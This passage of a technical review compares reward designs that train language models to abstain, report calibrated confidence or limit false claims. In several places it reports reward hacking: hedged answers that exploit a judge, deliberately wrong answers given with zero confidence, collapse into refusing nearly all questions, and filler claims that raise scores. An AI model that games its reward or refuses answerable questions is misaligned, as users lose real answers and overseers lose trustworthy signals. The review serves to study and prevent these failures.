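KARL gives more correct answers and more wrong ones than the fixed reward, so the better choice depends on how much errors matter. Gao and colleagues tested both models on four question sets, which makes eight comparisons. If each error loses 1 point, KARL scores higher in seven of them. If each error loses 2 points, the fixed reward scores higher in five.

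Most of KARL's gain seems to come from the first stage. When Gao and colleagues left it out and used the new reward throughout, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to the result of the fixed reward. Giving no credit for abstaining during the whole first stage also failed, because the model stopped abstaining and the second stage never sampled an abstention to reinforce.

The method also needs difficult training questions. After training on questions that Llama could already answer about 90% of the time, the model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions that Llama could answer about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the standard set.

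Gao and colleagues also found that when a single judge model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, training encouraged vague responses that contained both an answer and an admission of doubt. These exploited the judge, which could count them as correct if the answer was right and as abstentions if it was wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" before using the judge to check correctness.

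### AWA-RL: a refusal reward for search agents

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to search agents, which run several searches before they answer. Refusing is much easier than searching, so an agent can learn to refuse too soon. The paper's method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for refusing. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the agent's chance of being correct is greater than the refusal reward.

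Before this training begins, they measure how often a version of the agent trained without a refusal option answers each question correctly. Call this share p, with a minimum of 0.05. The basic refusal reward is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the reward is one minus the estimated chance of success. Smaller values make refusing less attractive.

With γ set to 0.2, the value that worked best, the refusal reward is 1 − 0.8^0.2 = 0.04 for an easy question with p = 0.8 and 1 − 0.1^0.2 = 0.37 for a hard one with p = 0.1. Answering earns an average of 0.8 on the easy question and 0.1 on the hard one, so the agent should answer the first and refuse the second.

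The method then compares the refusal rate in each batch with an expected rate, the average of the basic refusal rewards. If a batch contains equal numbers of these two questions, the expected rate is (0.04 + 0.37)/2, or about 21%. Write R for the basic reward, a for the actual refusal rate and e for the expected rate. The adjusted reward is

- R − (1 + R)(a − e)/(1 − e) when the agent refuses too much
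- R + (1 − R)(e − a)/e when it refuses too little

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for answering | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Refusal reward if the agent refuses 21% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Refusal reward if it refuses 40% | −0.21 | 0.03 |
| Refusal reward if it refuses 10% | 0.54 | 0.69 |

When the agent refuses 40% of the time, even the hard question is worth attempting. Zhang and colleagues smooth the refusal rate over several steps and round the correction, so that random variation between batches doesn't keep changing the reward.

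Without the correction, this differs less from a fixed threshold than it appears to. An agent whose chance of success matches the estimate p should answer when p is above 1 − p^γ. At γ = 1 the threshold is 50%, the same as with a penalty of 1 for errors. At γ = 0.2 it is about 25%, which corresponds to a penalty of one third of a point.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the results over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The agents in the table first learned to search by imitating 5,000 successful examples from a stronger model.

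| Refusal reward | Correct | Refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.2 and was more accurate when it answered. With γ = 0.5, it gave slightly more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.4 but was slightly less accurate when it answered.

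The difference was much larger for agents that skipped the imitation stage. A fixed refusal reward of 0.05 made them refuse 99.9% of questions, although it should encourage refusal only when the chance of success is below 5%. A likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes a refusal reward of 0.05 as strong as one of 0.9 when a group contains only refusals and wrong answers. AWA-RL also normalises its rewards, but its correction can make the refusal reward negative, which normalisation does not undo. With AWA-RL and γ at 0.2, the agents that skipped imitation refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

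The evidence covers one model and one kind of task. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the agent may refuse more questions about minority cultures or in less common languages, because refusing is rewarded more where the model is weak.

### Explicit Risk Thresholding: a target in the prompt

Neither KARL nor AWA-RL lets a user choose the threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, draws a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each training question. They prompted the model to answer only if it was more than t confident, and included the matching penalty for an error, t/(1 − t), in the prompt.

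Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested on AIME 2024. It gave fewer wrong answers as training progressed, but refused to answer about equally often whatever target the prompt gave. It refused too often at a target of 0, where it should always answer, and was still overconfident at a target of 1.

Wu and colleagues blamed the random targets for making training noisy, and had the model state its confidence instead. Their penalties did vary widely. With targets spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the questions carry a penalty above 1, a tenth carry one above 9 and a hundredth carry one above 99. Mohamadi and colleagues offered a different explanation, that one model struggles to handle every penalty because it lacks the capacity.

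### RLEC: the first model to follow its target

He and colleagues showed in October 2026 that one small model can learn to follow many targets. Their method, RLEC, omits the division by the standard deviation, which had hidden the penalty. This exposes the model to the full range of penalties, so RLEC also multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, where t is the target and b controls how much the rewards shrink at high targets. A correct answer then earns (1 − t)^b, an abstention 0 and an error −t(1 − t)^(b−1).

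The threshold stays the same for every b. The average reward for answering is

q(1 − t)^b − (1 − q)t(1 − t)^(b−1) = (1 − t)^(b−1) × (q − t)

The first factor on the right is positive for any target below 1, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when q is above t. The table shows the rewards for correct and wrong answers at three targets.

| Target t | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
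| 0.1 | +1 / −0.11 | +0.95 / −0.11 | +0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.71 / −0.71 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1 / −9 | +0.32 / −2.85 | +0.1 / −0.9 |

RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large early penalties teach the model to treat targets differently, and the smaller later ones keep training stable. Unlike KARL's two stages, this schedule never changes which answers are worth giving. (The medical model Baichuan-M3 also changes the weight of its factuality reward during training.)

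He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems, and half came from HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. They tested the models on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed as the target rose.

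On AIME problems, abstentions also rose fairly smoothly as He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range the model had not been trained on. At low targets, the model withheld many wrong answers and almost no correct ones. Learning to abstain lowered accuracy only slightly. At a target of 0, the smaller model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers.

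An average accuracy of 81% is still well short of a 90% target, and accuracy differed widely between subjects. For each benchmark, He and colleagues averaged the shortfall over ten targets from 0% to 90%, counting it as zero whenever the model met the target. A model that was always wrong would fall short by 45 percentage points on average.

| Benchmark | Shortfall, 4B model | Shortfall, 30B model |
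|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0 | 0 |
| HotpotQA (questions with documents) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts from memory) | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts from memory) | 38.1 | 36.8 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, the 4B model's shortfall was barely smaller than the 38.9 points after ordinary training. The model abstained more, which halved the points it lost to errors, but the answers it gave were almost as unreliable as before. On both sets of questions that test recall of facts, a model that always abstained would have scored higher than either RLEC model.

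He and colleagues point out that the models lack many of these facts, so there are few answerable questions to pick out. That does not explain why the models also answered questions whose answers they did not know. Part of the reason may be that the training data contained only mathematics problems and questions that came with documents, with none that tested memory alone.

### Why the size of the reward matters

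When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout training, the model's abstention rates were nearly the same for every target. At that setting, the gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer is always 1, so subtracting the group's average gives the same advantages for every target unless the group contains an abstention. With b at 0, the gap is 1.11 at a target of 0.1 and 10 at a target of 0.9, so the advantages depend on the target in every group with both correct and wrong answers.

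The schedule matters less. Keeping b at 0 gave a slightly higher average score than raising it on a schedule (0.222 versus 0.214), but He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it preserved more of the model's ability to answer.

An independent experiment from the same month found a similar result. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with targets of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. They also omitted the division by the standard deviation, but used the rewards 1 − t, 0 and −t throughout, which is RLEC with b fixed at 1. Raising the target in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control model whose reward ignored the stated target.

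Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions, and the results varied widely across three runs, so b may not be the only reason for the weak response. A separate model that judged each answer worked better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

Imitation training is also fragile. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on examples that answered or abstained correctly for targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should answer more questions at lower targets, but it answered only 17% at an untrained target of 0.3, compared with 31% at 0.5. After training on four targets, it answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when the prompt also asked it to keep the reply to a few words, it answered 93%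 at 0.75.

### Stating the scoring rule without training

This training would be unnecessary if models already followed a scoring rule in the prompt, but early tests were discouraging. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for correct answers, errors and refusals on multiple-choice questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also told models the penalty, λ. According to Moon, leading models in the first test refused more as the penalty grew but often made choices that lost points, and models in the second hardly changed how often they abstained.

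In November 2026 Moon separated two things that a prompt stating the scoring rule can do: tell the model that it may abstain, and tell it when abstaining scores higher on average than answering. The tests covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t points for abstaining, so answering scores higher on average only when q, the probability that the answer is correct, is above t.

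At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

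With the line in place, the models already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for an increase. That does not fully explain the lack of response, because four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Individual decisions were also often inconsistent. If a model follows the rule and its estimate of its chance of being correct stays the same, it should never abstain at a low threshold and then answer the same question at a higher one. Without the extra line, one version of OLMo 3 did this on 40% of questions, and the average across the 12 versions was 13.5%.

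The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy could explain some of this, so Moon also gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models then only had to compare that probability with the threshold, but they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and larger models may respond more strongly. Four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a model that always abstains.

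## Replacing the refusal option with a scored confidence report

The models in Moon's tests chose badly between answering and abstaining even when the prompt gave them the probability of being right. Another design leaves that choice to a program, which can compare a probability with a threshold exactly. The model answers every question and states its confidence c, between 0 and 1. The reward credits a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for confidence that is too high or too low. After training, the program shows the answer if c is above a threshold t, and otherwise shows "I don't know".

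Training does not use the threshold, so one model can serve users with different penalty weights. For example, at a confidence of 0.78, the program shows the answer when λ is 3 and withholds it when λ is 4.

### The Brier penalty

A standard penalty is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

penalty = (Y − c)²

Here Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

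| Stated confidence c | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is zero when c equals q, so honest confidence gives the lowest expected penalty. When q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating either 0.5 or 0.9. A scoring method with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

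Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this penalty with one point for a correct answer. Their method is called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, and its reward is

Y − (Y − c)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

He and colleagues prove that this reward is closely related to the three-outcome rewards. Suppose the program drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and showed the answer only if c was above t, scoring 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. RLCR's reward is twice the average of that score. For example, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses t points at every threshold below 0.9 and nothing at higher ones. Its average loss is 0.405, which doubles to 0.81. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds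 at once, whereas TruthRL trains it for one.

The design also removes one of Che and colleagues' three conditions for refusal collapse, because the model cannot refuse during training. Every reward therefore depends on whether the model's answer is right. In the simulation where a model trained with an error penalty refused every question, a model trained on its confidence answered 44.2%, compared with 46.9% for the ideal model.

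The penalty has to cover the whole range of confidence, including values the program will later reject. When Che and colleagues gave the same score to every confidence below a threshold of 0.75, the simulated model's confidence settled at 0.7499.

### RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation or the KL penalty. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions lacked both paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked one. They trained a second version on 15,000 maths problems. The comparison models received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and stated their confidence only when tested.

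The table uses two measures of confidence. To compute the calibration error, the researchers sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the result for ordinary reinforcement learning first and RLCR second.

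| Training data and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
| Maths, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

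RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error and changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. AUROC matters more for deciding when to refuse. A model that stated 62% on every HotpotQA question would have almost no calibration error, but any threshold would either show all its answers or hide them all. An AUROC of 0.69 is a clear improvement on chance, but when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one still ranks higher almost a third of the time.

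On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still about 21 to 25 points off on average. It also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. The method also helped OLMo-2-7B, with an error of 0.09 instead of 0.38, but it helped Qwen3-8B less (0.23 instead of 0.36).

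A separate classifier is a serious alternative to RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7B model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. On maths, the classifier's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. On datasets outside the training data, RLCR did slightly better, and it needs only one model.

They also compared RLCR with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.31. But they measured it with a prompt that told the model never to abstain, so the result does not show which design produces better refusals.

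### Why correctness needs enough weight

The Brier penalty alone does not reward accuracy. If a model honestly reports its probability q of being right, its expected penalty is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore loses 0.21 points on average, but it can avoid the loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

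Damani and colleagues took a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made accurate and trained it further with the Brier penalty alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which brought both its calibration error and its accuracy to zero.

Che and colleagues worked out how many points a correct answer must earn to prevent this. If it earns α points and the model reports honestly, then

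expected reward = αq − q(1 − q) = (α − 1)q + q²

slope with respect to q = α − 1 + 2q

When α is 0, the slope is negative for every q below 0.5, so the model earns more on hard questions by answering wrong and reporting low confidence. When α is above 1, the slope is positive everywhere. RLCR uses α = 1, where the slope is 2q and shrinks to zero as q does. The table shows how much the expected reward changes when a model that is always wrong on a question becomes right some of the time.

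| Points for a correct answer, α | q rises from 0 to 0.05 | q rises from 0 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0475 | −0.21 |
| 1 (RLCR) | +0.0025 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.0525 | +0.39 |

This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof that, when confidence is honest, an answer more likely to be right always earns more reward under RLCR. But the extra reward is very small on questions the model almost never gets right, and questions about obscure facts are often of this kind. The weakness did little visible harm on HotpotQA, where RLCR raised accuracy from 39.7% before training to 62.1%. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 and use 2.

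### A logarithmic penalty

The logarithmic scoring rule is also proper. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 points at 0.99, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (*Rewarding Doubt*, 2025) trained models with this penalty and no reward for correctness. To stop the model from giving wrong answers on purpose, they generated each answer first and held it fixed, so training changed only how the model stated its confidence. The model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and they moved the two extremes slightly inwards to keep the penalty finite.

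Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 after training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had a similar calibration error (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.82).

Results varied for another model and on other types of question. After training on the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B still had a calibration error of 0.13, down from 0.36. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the trained Llama model on medical exam questions, its error was 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the original model. On common-sense questions, its error did not improve (0.29, compared with 0.28 for the original), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

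Holding the answers fixed protects accuracy but also prevents the model from improving it. Training answers and confidence together with a logarithmic penalty brings back the incentive to be wrong. With α points for a correct answer, the slope of the expected reward becomes

α + ln(q / (1 − q))

The logarithm falls without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite α keeps the slope positive. When α is 1, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 points. An honest attempt earns more on average only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

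Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model gave the invalid answer nearly every time under the logarithmic penalty, so its accuracy was zero, but it kept predicting under the Brier penalty and was right 34.4% of the time.

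On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse, so a model does not always learn to exploit a harmful incentive. It reached 59.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's results.

### Training on the questions that caused refusal collapse

Che and colleagues tried a correctness weight of 2 on the same mixture of trivia questions that had made Qwen2.5 models refuse almost everything, again with a threshold of 82%. The table shows results for the 1.5B model at the start and end of three runs, and for the 7B model at the end of one run. Coverage is the share of easy questions on which the model's confidence was above the threshold.

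| | 1.5B, start | 1.5B, end | 7B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 47% | 78% to 81% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 43% | 69% | 94% |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Under the error penalty, the same 1.5B model had almost stopped answering easy questions within ten steps, but the new reward increased coverage. The smaller model's stated confidence was still poor. At 69% accuracy, stating 69% confidence on every question would give an average penalty of 0.21. The program also withheld answers to about a fifth of the easy questions, which the model could answer correctly more than 90% of the time.

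Che and colleagues computed the confidence in these runs with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations after it had read the question, rather than taking it from the model's words. The runs therefore support their argument about the reward, but they do not show that a model trained this way would include a reliable confidence estimate in its response. RLCR provides that evidence, although with a correctness weight of 1 and on different questions.

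Che and colleagues' argument also assumes that the checker grades answers accurately, but a judge model may give credit to vague or hedged answers. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has a 55% chance of being accepted, and the reward trains the model to report 55%. If hedged answers are more likely to be accepted, the reward also encourages hedging. They therefore limit their claims to answers that a program can grade.

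### Stated confidence and commitment to an answer

A more basic objection is that a model's stated confidence may measure something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and Kimi K2. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence. In a later, separate step, the model was shown its answer and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

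The stated confidence predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Kumaran also measured confidence from the probabilities that some of the models assigned to their answers, and this measure predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

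A gap of this kind does not prove that stated confidence contains anything unrelated to the truth. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, that confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, even if it is nothing more than a noisy estimate of being right. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that answered without written reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This supports the objection as long as the answer probabilities capture most of the model's information about its chance of being right.

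A probe might not avoid the problem. In Gemma 4, probes that read the activations just after an answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

None of these models had been trained with a calibration reward, which ties confidence directly to correctness. *Rewarding Doubt* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness, which suggests that such training can work, at least on questions similar to the training set. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the test with a later choice, so the trained confidence may still partly reflect the model's commitment to its answer. If it does, a program that applies a confidence threshold could accept a wrong answer because the model is committed to it.

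### RLCR against RLEC

RLCR needs an outside program to turn confidence into refusals, while RLEC trains the model to follow a target stated in the prompt. He and colleagues also trained their Qwen3 models with RLCR and tested them on the same eight benchmarks and ten targets as RLEC. They kept an RLCR answer if its stated confidence was at least the target.

In the table, accuracy is measured on every question, with abstention switched off. The shortfall is again the average amount by which accuracy missed the target. The score uses the same points as the random-threshold example above (1 − t, −t and 0), and it is a fair comparison because both methods train on versions of it. The eight benchmarks are weighted equally in all figures.

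| Model and method | Accuracy | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary training | 47.1% | 15.1 | 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 15.6 | 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 11.4 | 0.153 |
| 30B, ordinary training | 52.3% | 13.0 | 0.088 |
| 30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 9.2 | 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 8.3 | 0.188 |

Both methods scored well above ordinary training, with almost no loss in accuracy. RLCR scored higher with the small model and RLEC with the large one.

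The 4B shortfalls make RLCR look worse than it probably was. Its shortfall is exactly 9.0 points on four of the eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it answered 93% of all questions correctly and should have met every target. The model probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 or higher on those four benchmarks, so it gave no answers at the 90% target. Counting its accuracy as zero at that target adds 90/10 = 9 points to the shortfall. Without those four entries and a similar one for RLEC, the average shortfalls would be about 11 points for RLCR and 10 for RLEC.

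At 30B, nearly all of RLEC's lead in score comes from the two benchmarks that test facts from memory. RLEC scored −0.015 on AA-Omniscience and −0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified, while RLCR scored −0.173 and −0.311. RLEC withheld more bad answers, although all four scores are below zero. At 4B, RLCR was slightly ahead on these questions, so the evidence does not establish that either method is better for factual recall.

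He and colleagues found that the 30B models had similar error rates at equal coverage. RLEC could be made more cautious, reaching lower coverage than any threshold on RLCR's confidence allowed. It also offered finer control, in steps of 0.01. The RLCR model's confidence scores were all multiples of 0.1, although its prompt allowed more decimal places, so thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 would produce the same refusals.

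## Crediting and penalising individual claims in long answers

One penalty or one confidence score is enough for an answer that is right or wrong as a whole, but a short biography can contain thirty claims. The model's confidence may be high for the birthplace and low for the dates and prizes. For such answers, the checker extracts the claims and labels each one as supported or not. The reward formula then combines the number of supported claims, S, and the total number of claims, T, into one score. The choice of formula determines when adding another claim raises that score.

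### When one more claim pays

The simplest formula extends the three-outcome reward to claims. Each supported claim earns 1, each unsupported claim loses λ, and a claim that the model leaves out earns nothing:

S − λ(T − S)

As with short answers, adding a claim increases the expected reward when q, its probability of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold does not depend on the quality of the rest of the answer.

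If the reward is instead factual precision, S/T, adding a claim with probability q of being right gives an average precision of (S + q)/(T + 1), which is an improvement only if q is above S/T. A claim with a 60% chance of being right therefore raises the average precision of an answer that is below 60% and lowers that of an answer above it. To maximise precision, a model should state only the fact it is surest of.

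A bonus for detail, such as w × ln(1 + S), lowers this threshold because each supported claim also increases the bonus. The weight w scales the bonus.

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every claim in the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If errors are independent, adding a claim multiplies the chance of getting the reward by q, the probability that the claim is correct, so adding a doubtful claim never raises that chance. For example, adding a claim with a q of 0.6 cuts a 50% chance to 30%.

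The table applies these rewards to an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 and a possible further claim with a q of 0.6. It includes S/(T + 1), a version of precision that avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims.

| Reward | Another claim pays when | Reward now | Average reward with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, λ = 1 | q > 0.5 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Sum, λ = 2 | q > 0.67 | 4 | 3.8 |
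| S/T | q > 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| S/(T + 1) | q > 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.717 |
| S/(T + 1) + 0.2 × ln(1 + S) | q is above about 0.58 | 1.167 | 1.169 |
| All or nothing | never | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, adding the claim lowers S/(T + 1) by 0.0106 on average. If the claim is right, the bonus rises by w × ln(10/9), or 0.105w. At q = 0.6, the average rise is 0.063w, so adding the claim increases the average reward when w is above about 0.17.

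For long answers, the threshold with a bonus is roughly p²/(p + w), where p is the current precision. At a precision of 0.8, setting w to 0.01 lowers the threshold only to 0.79, and setting it to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.71.

The last row shows a weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. Two claims are already wrong, so the answer earns 0, and it would still earn 0 if the model added another error or corrected only one of the two.

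### Chen and colleagues: precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, use the reward

S/(T + 1) + w × ln(1 + S) + v × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The judge is a language model that compares the answer with one from the model before training. An output in the wrong format earns −1.

Adding 1 to T also slightly favours longer answers. A fully correct answer earns 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty.

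They trained Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation on 3,000 prompts and then with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, sampling four responses to each. Another model wrote the prompts, using real user requests and existing factual questions as examples. They checked the responses with VeriScore, which extracts the claims, runs a web search for each one and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for different weights. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original model.

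| Detail weight w | Relevance weight v | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model uses a relevance weight of 0.1 and no detail bonus. It cut the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and produced 23% more supported claims. Biographies remained difficult, with a precision of only 47.1%.

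Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone tends to shorten answers, but here the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 without a detail bonus. The extra 1 in the denominator, the imitation stage or the training prompts may have helped. Relevance was a problem, though: when the reward had no relevance term, GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers, and adding a small detail bonus made this worse.

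Counting true and false claims cannot detect this problem. With a penalty of 1, the simple sum gives the model in the third row 38.3 − 10.5 = 27.8 points, the highest in the table, although its answers had the lowest win rate. The relevance term corrects much of this, but at a v of 0.1, losing the comparison lowers the reward no more than a 0.1 drop in the precision term does. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that filler claims still raise the reward.

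The detail bonus works roughly as expected from the threshold formula. With the relevance term in place, raising w from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones per answer. About 71% of the additional claims were supported, close to the 73% in the shorter answers. The longer answers would have a higher total value for a user who gives one error less weight than about 2.5 correct claims, but GPT-4o's judgments did not favour them.

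Chen and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO, which reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%, 16.6 points below GRPO's. They chose the DPO pairs by precision, without a relevance test. GRPO without the relevance term had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the gap seems to come from that term and not from online training.

They used different language models for training and testing, but both stages relied on VeriScore's method, and no people checked the results.

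### CURE: a fixed cost for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a version of the sum. Their method, CURE, gives each supported claim 1 − ε and each unsupported claim −ε, so the total is

S − εT

This is the earlier sum on a different scale, because

S − λ(T − S) = (1 + λ)(S − tT)

where t is the threshold λ/(1 + λ). The cost per claim, ε, is therefore the threshold itself. Liu and Wang set it to 0.6, which corresponds to a λ of 1.5. In the worked example, the further claim with a q of 0.6 would exactly break even.

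Group normalisation does less harm here than with short answers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ in the equation but not the threshold t. The threshold still affects the advantages whenever the responses in a group contain different numbers of claims.

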